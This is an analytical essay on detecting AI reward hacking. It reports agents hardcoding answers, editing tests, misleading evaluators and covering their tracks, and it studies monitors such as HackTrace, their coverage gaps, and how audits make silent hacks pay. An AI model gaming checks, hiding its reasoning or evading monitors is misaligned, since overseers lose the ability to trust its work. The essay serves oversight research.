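A doctor who reads an AI-written note of an appointment has a similar advantage, because she was there. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that listens to the appointment and drafts the note. Some scribes have used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, an Associated Press article, that Whisper sometimes invented whole sentences.

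In one recording, a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they were Black. In another, it made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". One group of computer scientists found 187 such inventions in more than 13,000 short, clear recordings, at most about one per 70 recordings. An engineer working with longer recordings found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcriptions. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia judged nearly 40% of the inventions they examined to be harmful or concerning.

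People could identify these errors by comparing the text with the audio. Koenecke and Sloane got their audio from TalkBank, a research archive that keeps recordings. A careful reader might question "hyperactivated antibiotics" without hearing the audio, because no such drug exists. The added words about race are much harder to spot, since a real speaker could have said them.

Nabla sold a Whisper-based tool for transcribing medical visits. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. The company erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

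Saunders was right about later checks, but a doctor could still catch errors from memory, and Nabla required doctors to edit and approve each note. With the audio deleted, that is the only informed review a note can get, and it happens soon after the appointment, when the doctor may be in a hurry. A colleague who later doubts the note has nothing to compare it with, a researcher can't count the errors that doctors missed, and the company can't transcribe the appointment again with a better model.

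Whisper tended to invent text around pauses, background sounds and music. Researchers weren't certain why, and nothing in the report suggests that it was reward hacking. But a scribe trained on doctors' approval could learn to write notes that doctors sign quickly. Deleting the audio would hide any resulting distortions, just as it hides ordinary mistakes.

Medical providers still commonly delete recordings. In November 2026 Nabla stored no audio by default and kept clinical notes for 14 days, a period its clients could change. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot keeps them for up to 90, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. UCSF Health permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. The draft note stays in the patient's medical record with the doctor's edits, which can show the errors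 she caught but not the ones she missed.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, or to keep both for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Patients can request a copy of a recording while it exists, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion when they receive a request. A patient who notices a mistake the following year will probably be too late to get a copy.

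Organisations have good reasons to delete this material. A recording of an appointment may contain things the patient has told nobody else, and each extra copy could leak. An organisation could reduce this risk and still check its scribe by keeping the audio from only a random sample of appointments, with the patients' agreement. This wouldn't recover the source of a particular disputed note, but it would show how often the notes were wrong.

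*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, a 2026 article, proposes using saved transcripts to audit medical care. Its definition of a "high-fidelity transcript" includes measured error rates, and measuring them would require the audio from at least some appointments. If a hospital kept only the transcripts, any sentences the software had invented would look like part of the conversation.

### Persuasion in recorded conversations

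To measure persuasion, researchers need to know what people believed before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recorded both, along with the messages. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion.

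| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's additional shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy proposals, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to AI, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's opinion. The tool could also show what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterward but did not become significantly more persuasive.

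In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This shows that the conversations could change behavior as well as survey answers, although giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice.

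The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it could produce. It wrote an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write short messages at roughly the debaters' speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to identify falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

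The AI systems weren't reward hacking here, because the researchers had asked them to persuade. But suppose a developer trained an assistant to inform voters and measured its success by how much their opinions changed. The assistant could then score well by making many claims, true or false. The participants' trust would be a poor safeguard, since they rarely noticed false claims.

Different findings in the study depended on different records. If the researchers had kept the ratings and donations but no messages, they would still know that AI was more persuasive and by how much, and that participants thought the slower AI made weaker arguments and taught them less. But they couldn't have counted the claims or checked their accuracy, and the debaters couldn't have reviewed their old conversations.

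If the researchers had kept the messages but not the ratings or donations, they could have checked every claim without knowing whether any of them persuaded anyone. A false argument that changed somebody's mind would be hard to distinguish from one the reader ignored.

Without a record of either, the researchers would have had to question people later, after most of the effect had faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI's nor the human persuaders' effect on donations was still detectable. Without the original ratings, the AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points would probably have been too small to detect.

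Outsiders can repeat the statistical analysis, but they can read only 24 example conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld the rest under a policy of the UK's AI Security Institute, because transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The public files include measurements from the withheld transcripts, such as the claim counts, but outsiders can't check most of these against what the AI or the human wrote.

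All these conversations were typed, so the study can't show whether AI would have the same advantage in speech. Much of the AI's advantage seems to have depended on producing text faster than people could, and a speaking assistant can't deliver 294 words in a second.

### Saved chats and their use as evidence

Ordinary typed advice often lasts much longer than a medical recording. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* and OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* give these rules from mid-2026:

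| Material | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days, unless the user saves it |
| Audio of a dictated message | As long as the chat, then normally up to 30 days |
| Audio from record mode, which transcribes meetings | Until the transcription is finished |
| Transcript from record mode | As long as the organisation's administrator chooses |

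In September 2026 OpenAI still said that it usually keeps deleted chats for no more than 30 days. It keeps them longer for security or legal reasons, and may also keep chats that it has already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details. In business and university plans, an organisation's administrators may control retention, according to OpenAI's page about the New York Times's demands for user data in its lawsuit against the company.

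These rules preserve most typed advice by default, but the recipient can delete it. If Priya deleted the chat the day after her parser failed, then within about a month her company would probably be unable to recover the assistant's advice unless she had copied it. Record mode, like a scribe that deletes its audio, leaves the company with a transcript that it can keep indefinitely but cannot check against the meeting.

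Saved chats became central evidence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. After his death, they found his conversations with ChatGPT, which they quoted at length in their complaint. OpenAI denied responsibility, argued that the quotations were selective and gave the court the transcripts. Both sides could therefore argue about the same text, but the text alone couldn't settle whether ChatGPT had caused the death.

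The Raine family had more evidence than most reviewers of advice, because they could read the chats and knew what had happened afterward. An outside researcher who wants to know how often an assistant gives harmful advice usually cannot see the conversations and does not know what people did next.

Anthropic could study its own users' conversations. For its 2026 study of disempowerment, researchers used language models to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. This let them find patterns without reading every private chat themselves. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

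Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, as one would expect if an assistant can win approval at the user's expense. This doesn't prove that training on ratings caused the behavior. In most cases, the researchers also couldn't find out whether the user had sent the message or left the job after the chat.

### Speech that firms have to record

Speech often goes unrecorded because of privacy law. In 2026, 11 US states required everyone in a conversation to consent before anyone could record it, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the European Union's main directive on investment services, requires firms to record phone calls about clients' orders, including calls that were meant to lead to a trade but didn't.

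The firm must tell clients about the recording and keep it for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. Written notes are enough for a face-to-face conversation. If a client later complains that he never agreed to buy certain shares, he can ask for the recording and compare it with the trade. The firm's records would contain both the conversation and at least its immediate effect.

The rule applies to the firm's calls about orders, so it would presumably cover an AI system that took those orders by telephone. It doesn't cover all financial advice. A general conversation about saving for retirement, when no order is expected, could fall outside it even if the client acted on the advice years later.

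## Whether the record or the ability to check it mattered

Suppose Priya's company keeps the function with the three hardcoded dates and a chat from the same week in March, in which she asked an AI assistant whether the company should expand to the United States that year and it called the moment excellent. Six months later, both records are unchanged. A colleague who doubts the function can type in a fourth date, get the wrong answer, and know at once that it is broken. If the colleague doubts the advice, though, all they can do is reread it. The company did expand, and sales were poor, but nobody can rerun the year without the expansion to see whether they would have been worse.

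The two items are equally durable, so durability can't explain why the colleague could check only one of them. People may catch cheating in code mainly because they can rerun it, usually against tests with known answers. In that case the important property is *checkability*, which means that a reviewer who has the record can reliably tell good work from cheating.

### Four combinations of durable and checkable

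| Case | Does it last? | Can a reviewer check it? | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a repository | Yes | Yes | Run it on new dates at any time |
| Stored chat or essay | Yes | With difficulty | Reread it, often without anything to settle whether it is right |
| Live demonstration | No | Yes, on the spot | Ask for another date while the program is running |
| Unrecorded spoken advice | No | No | Ask the people who were there what they remember |

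Code in a repository differs from spoken advice in both durability and checkability, so comparing them can't show which property matters. Stored chats are durable but hard to check, and live demonstrations are the reverse, so these two cases separate the properties. If durability matters more, people should catch cheating in stored chats about as well as in repositories and tend to miss it in demonstrations. If checkability matters more, they should catch it in demonstrations about as well as in repositories and tend to miss it in stored chats.

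Real cases don't fit the table neatly. A reviewer who has the contract can easily check a chat that quotes it. Code can be hard to check, as with the edited date tests that were right for American customers but wrong for British ones. The audience at a demonstration can check only the dates that somebody thinks to try.

### If companies deleted every repository

Suppose every company deletes the files, version history and transcripts as soon as it has tested an agent's code. It keeps only the test results and a running copy of the program, which customers can use but whose code nobody can read.

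Reviewers would still catch the hardcoded dates if the hidden tests included a suitable fourth date. They would catch an edited test file if the system compared fingerprints before the deletion, and a copied fix if a monitor saw the agent run `git show` on the later commit. None of these checks needs the evidence for more than a few minutes. An impossibly high score would also survive, although nobody could inspect the program to see how the agent achieved it. Customers would still complain about wrong dates, and the company would learn from them that its parser was broken, but not whether the agent had cheated or made an honest mistake.

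Without a durable record, hacks that beat every check in use at the time would have escaped detection. For instance, nobody would have caught the hacks in Sakana's kernels or been able to search old SWE-bench runs for copied fixes.

### If every consultation were on tape

In the opposite case, an archive keeps a recording of every spoken consultation with an AI adviser, labelled with the model and the date, but nobody ever learns the right answer to any of the clients' questions.

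A reviewer could still catch some cheating, because it is possible to spot a contradiction without knowing the truth. If the adviser tells Priya, who wants to expand, that the company should do it this year, and tells her cautious co-director that it should wait, at least one of them has had bad advice. A researcher could test for this by asking the same question twice and changing only what the client seems to want to hear. A reviewer could also catch an adviser that misquoted a client, since the client's words are in the recording.

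An adviser that recommended expansion to everyone would pass both checks. Training on approval might also produce such an adviser, if most people who ask about expanding hope to be told yes. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 posed a milder version of this problem, because users could save their chats, but any single warm reply might have been deserved.

These two cases mostly support the objection. Without repositories, reviewers couldn't return to the code, but they would still learn most of what they needed from reading it once. If they had recordings but no answers to check them against, they would find little except contradictions, even after listening repeatedly.

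### A monitor that works while the agent writes

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that could catch some hacks before there is a finished file to store. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it computes thousands of numbers, called internal states, that don't appear in the text. HackTrace is a small program trained to recognize patterns in these numbers that accompany cheating. The model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them adds only about 3 milliseconds.

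The researchers collected 173,561 runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming-contest problems. The agent had up to three turns per problem and could edit both its solution and the test file in some runs, but only the solution in others. About a fifth of the runs contained cheating, but the researchers had told the agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and, when it couldn't edit the tests, that hardcoding was acceptable. Without that encouragement, the cheating rate fell from 22% to 0.9% when the tests were read-only, but stayed at about a fifth when the agent could edit them.

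OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs by examining the final files and the test results. The rest had failed and left the tests unchanged, so a simple rule labelled them as honest. The researchers then trained HackTrace on some problems and tested it on others.

They report its accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that the monitor gives a cheating run a higher score than an honest run on the same problem. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

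| Evidence the monitor used | All problems | Agent could edit tests | Tests were read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Both | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B prompted as a monitor, with no training | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |

The final files therefore added a little. Using internal states alone, the monitor put about 13 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order, and adding the files reduced this to about 3. The files helped most where the agent could edit the tests, which makes sense, because comparing the old and new test files directly shows a deleted test. With both, the monitor caught 99% of the cheating runs while flagging 1% of the honest ones.

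HackTrace could also give a useful warning before the agent finished. Its AUC was 0.917 halfway through the agent's last turn and 0.949 three-quarters of the way through. But the researchers obtained these figures by replaying stored runs and stopping at a fraction of the known final length. They didn't measure whether the monitor's score rose before the agent wrote the offending line or just after.

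A more basic limitation is that the labels came from the final files. If an agent edited a test, ran it and restored the original, GPT-5.4 would probably have labelled the run honest. The experiment therefore can't show whether internal states reveal hacks that the final files don't, and a monitor of this kind would be most valuable for detecting those hacks.

### Whether the monitor needed stored examples

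HackTrace can check a run without a stored record of it, but it was trained on 133,009 stored records of other runs. Arguably, this only moves the need for records to an earlier stage.

In principle, the researchers could have trained the monitor without an archive. A program could label each run as it ended, adjust the monitor slightly and delete the run. Each labeled run would need to exist for only a few seconds, and what the monitor had learned would remain in its settings.

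The archive let the researchers correct their mistakes. At first they sent GPT-5.4 only the runs that had passed the visible tests or changed them, and left out very short solutions. When they later had it judge more of the stored runs, it found another 8,413 cases of cheating, about a quarter of the final total, including many failed attempts. If the researchers had deleted each run after the first screening, they would have trained the monitor to treat these cases as honest.

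The stored runs also made it possible to compare two definitions of cheating on the same data. Where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful hacks were poor at recognizing hacking attempts in general. Six of the seven scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

A monitor can be useful even without examples. When the tests were read-only, the untrained Qwen3-8B monitor did almost as well as the trained ones. It did badly when the agent could edit the tests, but in that setting, a flag for whether the tests had changed had an AUC of 0.920. Whoever writes the prompt or chooses the flag has to know, or guess, that agents hardcode answers and edit tests. Programmers could probably guess both tricks without seeing a recorded case. They would be less likely to guess that a kernel could pass by returning an old answer from memory.

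Jiang and colleagues also used the HackTrace monitor during training, subtracting its score from the agent's reward. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating, compared with 1% to 5% under a strong penalty. The monitor scored new runs in this case, and no one went back to a stored one.

But a live monitor can stop working without warning. The researchers tried the same thing with a detector that counted words in the final files. Its AUC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the agent kept cheating but largely stopped writing comments. From the detector's scores alone, the researchers would have concluded that the cheating had nearly disappeared. They knew it hadn't because GPT-5.4 separately judged the passing solutions.

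### Evaluators who could run the code

The objection so far assumes that people who can run a program will find out whether it works. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers normally collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

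The researchers trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' answers before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They could read it, run it and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgments.

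For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human judgments to train a predictor. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This stand-in agreed with the evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

| Task | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
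|---|---|---|
| Reading, predictor trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, predictor trained on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The programming students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten still made more mistakes.

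The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student evaluator wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's were also harder to read, with more nested loops and fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's tests.

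These students had the file and could run it as often as they liked within ten minutes, so having a stored, runnable program isn't enough to ensure that reviewers catch its mistakes. The students lacked a good set of tests. The benchmark had an average of 34 per problem, written by people without a time limit, and the researchers used these to judge which programs were correct. When they trained a model to pass all of those tests, its programs improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. The researchers could easily check programs that the students found hard to check, so checkability depends on the reviewer as well as the code.

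The study can't show that code is easier to judge than arguments. The students approved fewer wrong answers than the readers did, but they also had more time and different skills. The study also used 2024 models with seven billion parameters, and only ten people judged the code.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal states. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. HackTrace, a later method that also reads internal states, does far better. One likely reason is that it was trained on labelled examples of cheating, while the earlier method relied on contrasting answers to general questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?" But HackTrace detects recognizable shortcuts, and many of the misleading programs in 2024 may have been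 wrong in other ways that short tests missed, so its results don't show that it would have caught them.

### Credence goods

Economists have studied buyers in a similar position since Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea of a credence good in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A credence good is one whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after the purchase. Car repairs are an example, whereas a buyer can inspect clothes before paying and judge wine after drinking it. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that a car owner can usually tell whether a repair solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. They cite a field experiment in which Athens taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the route on significantly longer detours.

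Some economists use the term for a different case, in which the buyer knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it. Organic food is the usual example, since an organic tomato may look and taste like any other. A benchmark result can have the same problem when a copied fix looks exactly like an original one. The hardcoded date parser is more like the wine, because a customer finds out it is bad by using it.

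For *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran a laboratory market with 936 students. Each buyer had an even chance of having a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. The seller knew, and could provide a cheap treatment that fixed only minor problems or an expensive one that fixed both. A seller could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a major problem, giving the expensive one for a minor problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

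The researchers varied two protections. Under *verifiability*, the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided, and the seller had to charge the price for that treatment. Similarly, a diff shows what an agent changed but not whether the project needed the change. Under *liability*, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. In theory, either protection alone should have made the market work perfectly.

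| Result without competition or reputation | Neither | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who chose to trade | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Major problems given the cheap treatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |

Verifiability alone made no significant difference to trade or efficiency. It should have worked, because an honest seller could set prices that earned her the same profit on both treatments, giving buyers no reason to suspect her. But only about 4% of price offers did this, and most gave the seller more profit on the cheap treatment. Verifiability seemed more useful when sellers had to compete for buyers. In that case, 34% of the possible gains were achieved with verifiability, compared with 13% with neither protection and 92% with liability alone.

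The analogy has several limits, so this experiment doesn't show that records are useless without a guarantee of results. Liability in the experiment made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved, rather than punishing cheating. The equivalent in coding would be a set of tests so complete that no wrong program could pass, and real tests are far less complete than that.

Buyers also learned their earnings after each round, so they already knew when a treatment had failed. Verifiability added little information about that kind of cheating and mainly prevented overcharging. Priya has no such figure when she wonders about the American expansion. The experiment is therefore closer to the case of code that fails in use than to the case of advice.

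Finally, a buyer who saw which treatment she had received could do little but refuse to trade next time. She couldn't pass the information to an investigator or have the seller retrained. Much of the value of a transcript comes from readers who weren't part of the original task, and the experiment had no such readers. The result is still a warning about records that show the person affected what somebody did but don't show her what she needed or give her a way to enforce it.

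### Which precondition survives

The third premise of the original claim was that people caught hacks in code using lasting records and would not have caught them otherwise. This is not true of every hack. Hidden tests can expose the hardcoded dates before anyone deletes the function, and a monitor can penalize a shortcut without keeping a copy of it. A record is also not enough by itself, since the students ran wrong programs and still approved them.

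Catching a hack requires a way to check the evidence of it while that evidence still exists. With the hardcoded dates, the tests can exist before the agent starts, so the evidence has to last only until they have run. With the Sakana kernels, the evidence had to last until an outsider read the published code.

Catching a hack therefore requires a lasting record when the first adequate check comes after the run. This version of premise 3 is nearly true by definition, so its importance depends on how many hacks get past the checks available at the time. In the HackTrace data, about a quarter of the cheating runs got the right label only on a second look, but the researchers could have caught many of those immediately with a broader first screening. Nobody has measured what share of hacks get past the initial checks in ordinary programming work.

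The same condition applies to advice, but people often have to wait longer to check it and may never be able to. A recording of an expert recommending leaded gasoline would have been almost impossible to judge at first. It would have been useful decades later only if somebody had kept it.

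## Why recorded cheating still goes unnoticed

A company can store all its transcripts and still miss most of the cheating in them. In the four-step model, a hack is detected only if a system records it, the record survives, someone reads it, and the reader recognizes the hack. AI developers have had trouble with all four steps.

### Runs outside the monitor's coverage

Large developers run too many agents for people to read more than a few of the transcripts, so monitors do most of the reading. If no monitor covers a run, probably nobody will review it, even if its transcript is saved. In the summer of 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to study its internal monitoring. They estimated that the monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable, according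 to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The review came out in October. It assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI has said that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups, according to IT Brief UK. The outside estimate is at least 60 times as large, but the two figures may refer to different models, dates or kinds of traffic.

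The share of runs that a monitor covers can also differ from the share of cheating that occurs in those runs. Suppose a company's monitor covers 900 of its 1,000 runs. If agents cheat in 2% of runs everywhere, 18 of the 20 hacks occur in covered runs. But if agents cheat in 20% of the 100 uncovered runs, perhaps because those involve unusual tasks, there are 20 hacks in the uncovered runs. Only 18 of the 38 hacks then occur in covered runs, although the monitor still covers 90% of all runs.

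The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in an unusual setting of this kind. OpenAI says in its August technical report that these test runs lacked the automatic review it uses in production. It believes this review would have detected the attack.

Agents have also tried to alter or erase records they could reach, including in internal tests at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* describes the attempts in those tests as unsuccessful.

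### Eight weeks of misuse at OpenAI

Before the attack, OpenAI's agents had spent weeks misusing an internal store of software packages. Rogero writes that this went on for over two months and that OpenAI didn't know about it until the store crashed. OpenAI's own timeline gives a shorter period and shows that some employees had noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
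|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent, stuck on an impossible task, tried to break into the store and accidentally left a file there | No reaction reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other notes in the store, asking for files | No reaction reported |
| Around 26 May | Agents used the store to reach the internet | A team saw an agent using the notes and cases of forbidden internet access |
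| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the store | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use made the store unavailable | Responders found the intrusion and took the store offline |
| 7–8 July | Agents built a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests |

The crash came 57 days after the first attempt. The gap is more than two months only if one counts to the start of the attack on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

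Unread evidence therefore explains only part of this failure. The responders in June knew that agents were using the store as a message board and that it was connected to suspicious network activity, but they apparently didn't think this was serious enough to stop the run. Even after the crash, the board's existence and the importance of the messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The people who had seen the evidence either didn't recognize what it meant or didn't get it to someone who would act on it. The four-step model leaves out the second problem because it ends when a reader recognizes the hack.

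OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The delay may also have affected the models. The agents that built the second message board had been trained while the first was available. Rogero concludes that training reinforced the habit of cooperating on exploits. That is plausible, but the dates alone can't show whether these agents learned to cooperate in training or worked it out again on their own.

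OpenAI preserved the store's contents when it took the store offline, which presumably helped it reconstruct the timeline. Outsiders can't easily check that timeline because, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the week of the attack. The account of May and June is therefore mostly OpenAI's own.

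### Hacks that a reader doesn't recognize

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a test set for measuring how often a monitor recognizes a hack in a transcript. Of its 517 transcripts, 249 are honest and 268 involve reward hacks of 54 kinds. For example, a user wants a program to meet a time requirement, and the agent changes the time limit instead of making the program faster.

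The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write these transcripts rather than collecting them from real work. They told it to make the hacks emerge gradually and to avoid obvious ones. The honest transcripts also had to be hard to clear of suspicion. Three software engineers then reviewed the material and accepted about 81% of it.

The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several side by side. The paper describes the second figure in one place as the share of hacks detected, but its definition of the score is different. It uses a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

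`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

GPT-5.2's score of 45% is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding hacks and one for finding honest runs. TRACE contains nearly equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score about 50%. A monitor that never raised a false alarm but caught only one hack in eight would also score about 45%, so the average doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 was guessing or which kind of mistake it was making.

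One explanation for the improvement is that the monitor can see from other transcripts what normal work looks like. Suppose five agents repair `parse_date`. If four swap the month and day and one changes how the tests count failures, a reader can ask why the last agent needed to touch the tests. A reader who saw only that agent's transcript might take the change for routine maintenance. This explanation fits the paper's finding that monitors did better when a group contained more honest runs. If most of the group had cheated in the same way, the honest run might have looked like the exception. A company whose agents widely use the same hack could therefore get little help from comparing their transcripts.

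The monitors recognized hacks that depended on the meaning of the task less often than hacks visible in the form of the code. People did well on both. This may partly explain why the results on TRACE differ from those on MALT, METR's collection of real transcripts, where GPT-5 caught 87% of the hacks. METR had found many of those hacks through telltale words and strange scores, whereas TRACE deliberately leaves out the easy cases. Neither collection shows how often a monitor would recognize a hack in an ordinary company's files, because nobody knows what mixture of hacks those files contain.

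A transcript can also lack the reasoning that would best help a reviewer spot the cheating. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, which gave five models 475 runs each, some models wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked them afterward, less than half the time they both named what they had done and called it wrong.

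Too much explanation can also mislead a reader. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the language models analyzing the Hugging Face transcripts were "very credulous" about the attackers' reasoning.

### Code too large to read

Hacks are harder to recognize in large programs because a hack may be spread across the code. *SpecBench* (2026) observes that coding agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves automatic tests as the main check. It gives agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an entire operating-system kernel, the central program that manages a computer's hardware.

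The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. The held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. For example, one visible test for a hotel's booking program might check that it reads a British date, and another that it prints a calendar. A held-out test would enter a booking for `03/04/2025` and check that it appears on 3 April. An agent could pass both visible tests with two pieces of code that don't work together. Each piece would look reasonable, so a reviewer wouldn't find a suspicious line like `if text == "03/04/2025"`.

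In *SpecBench*, all the leading agents passed essentially all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones. The paper treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, since an agent that had built what the specification described should pass both sets. But an honest agent could fail the held-out tests because it misunderstood how two features should fit together. Smaller models had larger gaps, which could mean that they hacked more or that they were worse at building large programs. A failed held-out test shows that the program doesn't work as specified, but a reviewer would need more evidence to establish why.

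### How penalties change the remaining hacks

Catching a hack also affects what a model does next if the developer uses the result in training. Suppose an agent can choose between an open hack, where it writes "I'll just hardcode the dates" in its reasoning, and a silent hack, where it makes the same edit without comment. Both pass the tests, so both earn a reward of 1. The developer then adds a monitor and gives no reward to any run the monitor flags.

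The recall figures from OpenAI's comparison provide convenient numbers. Its monitor caught 95% of hacks when it could see the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. If the developer audits a share q of the runs, the average rewards are:

```
open hack   = 1 − 0.95q
silent hack = 1 − 0.60q
```

| Share of runs audited | Average reward, open hack | Average reward, silent hack |
|---|---|---|
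| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.05 | 0.40 |

An honest attempt's average reward equals its probability of passing the tests. If the agent can solve a problem honestly 60% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.60 on average. A silent hack earns 0.70 when the developer audits half the runs and 0.40 when the developer audits all of them, so training should favor honest work in the second case. On a harder problem that the agent can solve only 20% of the time, the silent hack earns more than honest work even when the developer audits every run.

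In this example, more frequent audits make cheating less rewarding, which deters it on the easier problems. They also increase the advantage of a silent hack over an open one from zero to 0.35. The remaining hacks are on the hardest problems, and the agent no longer explains them.

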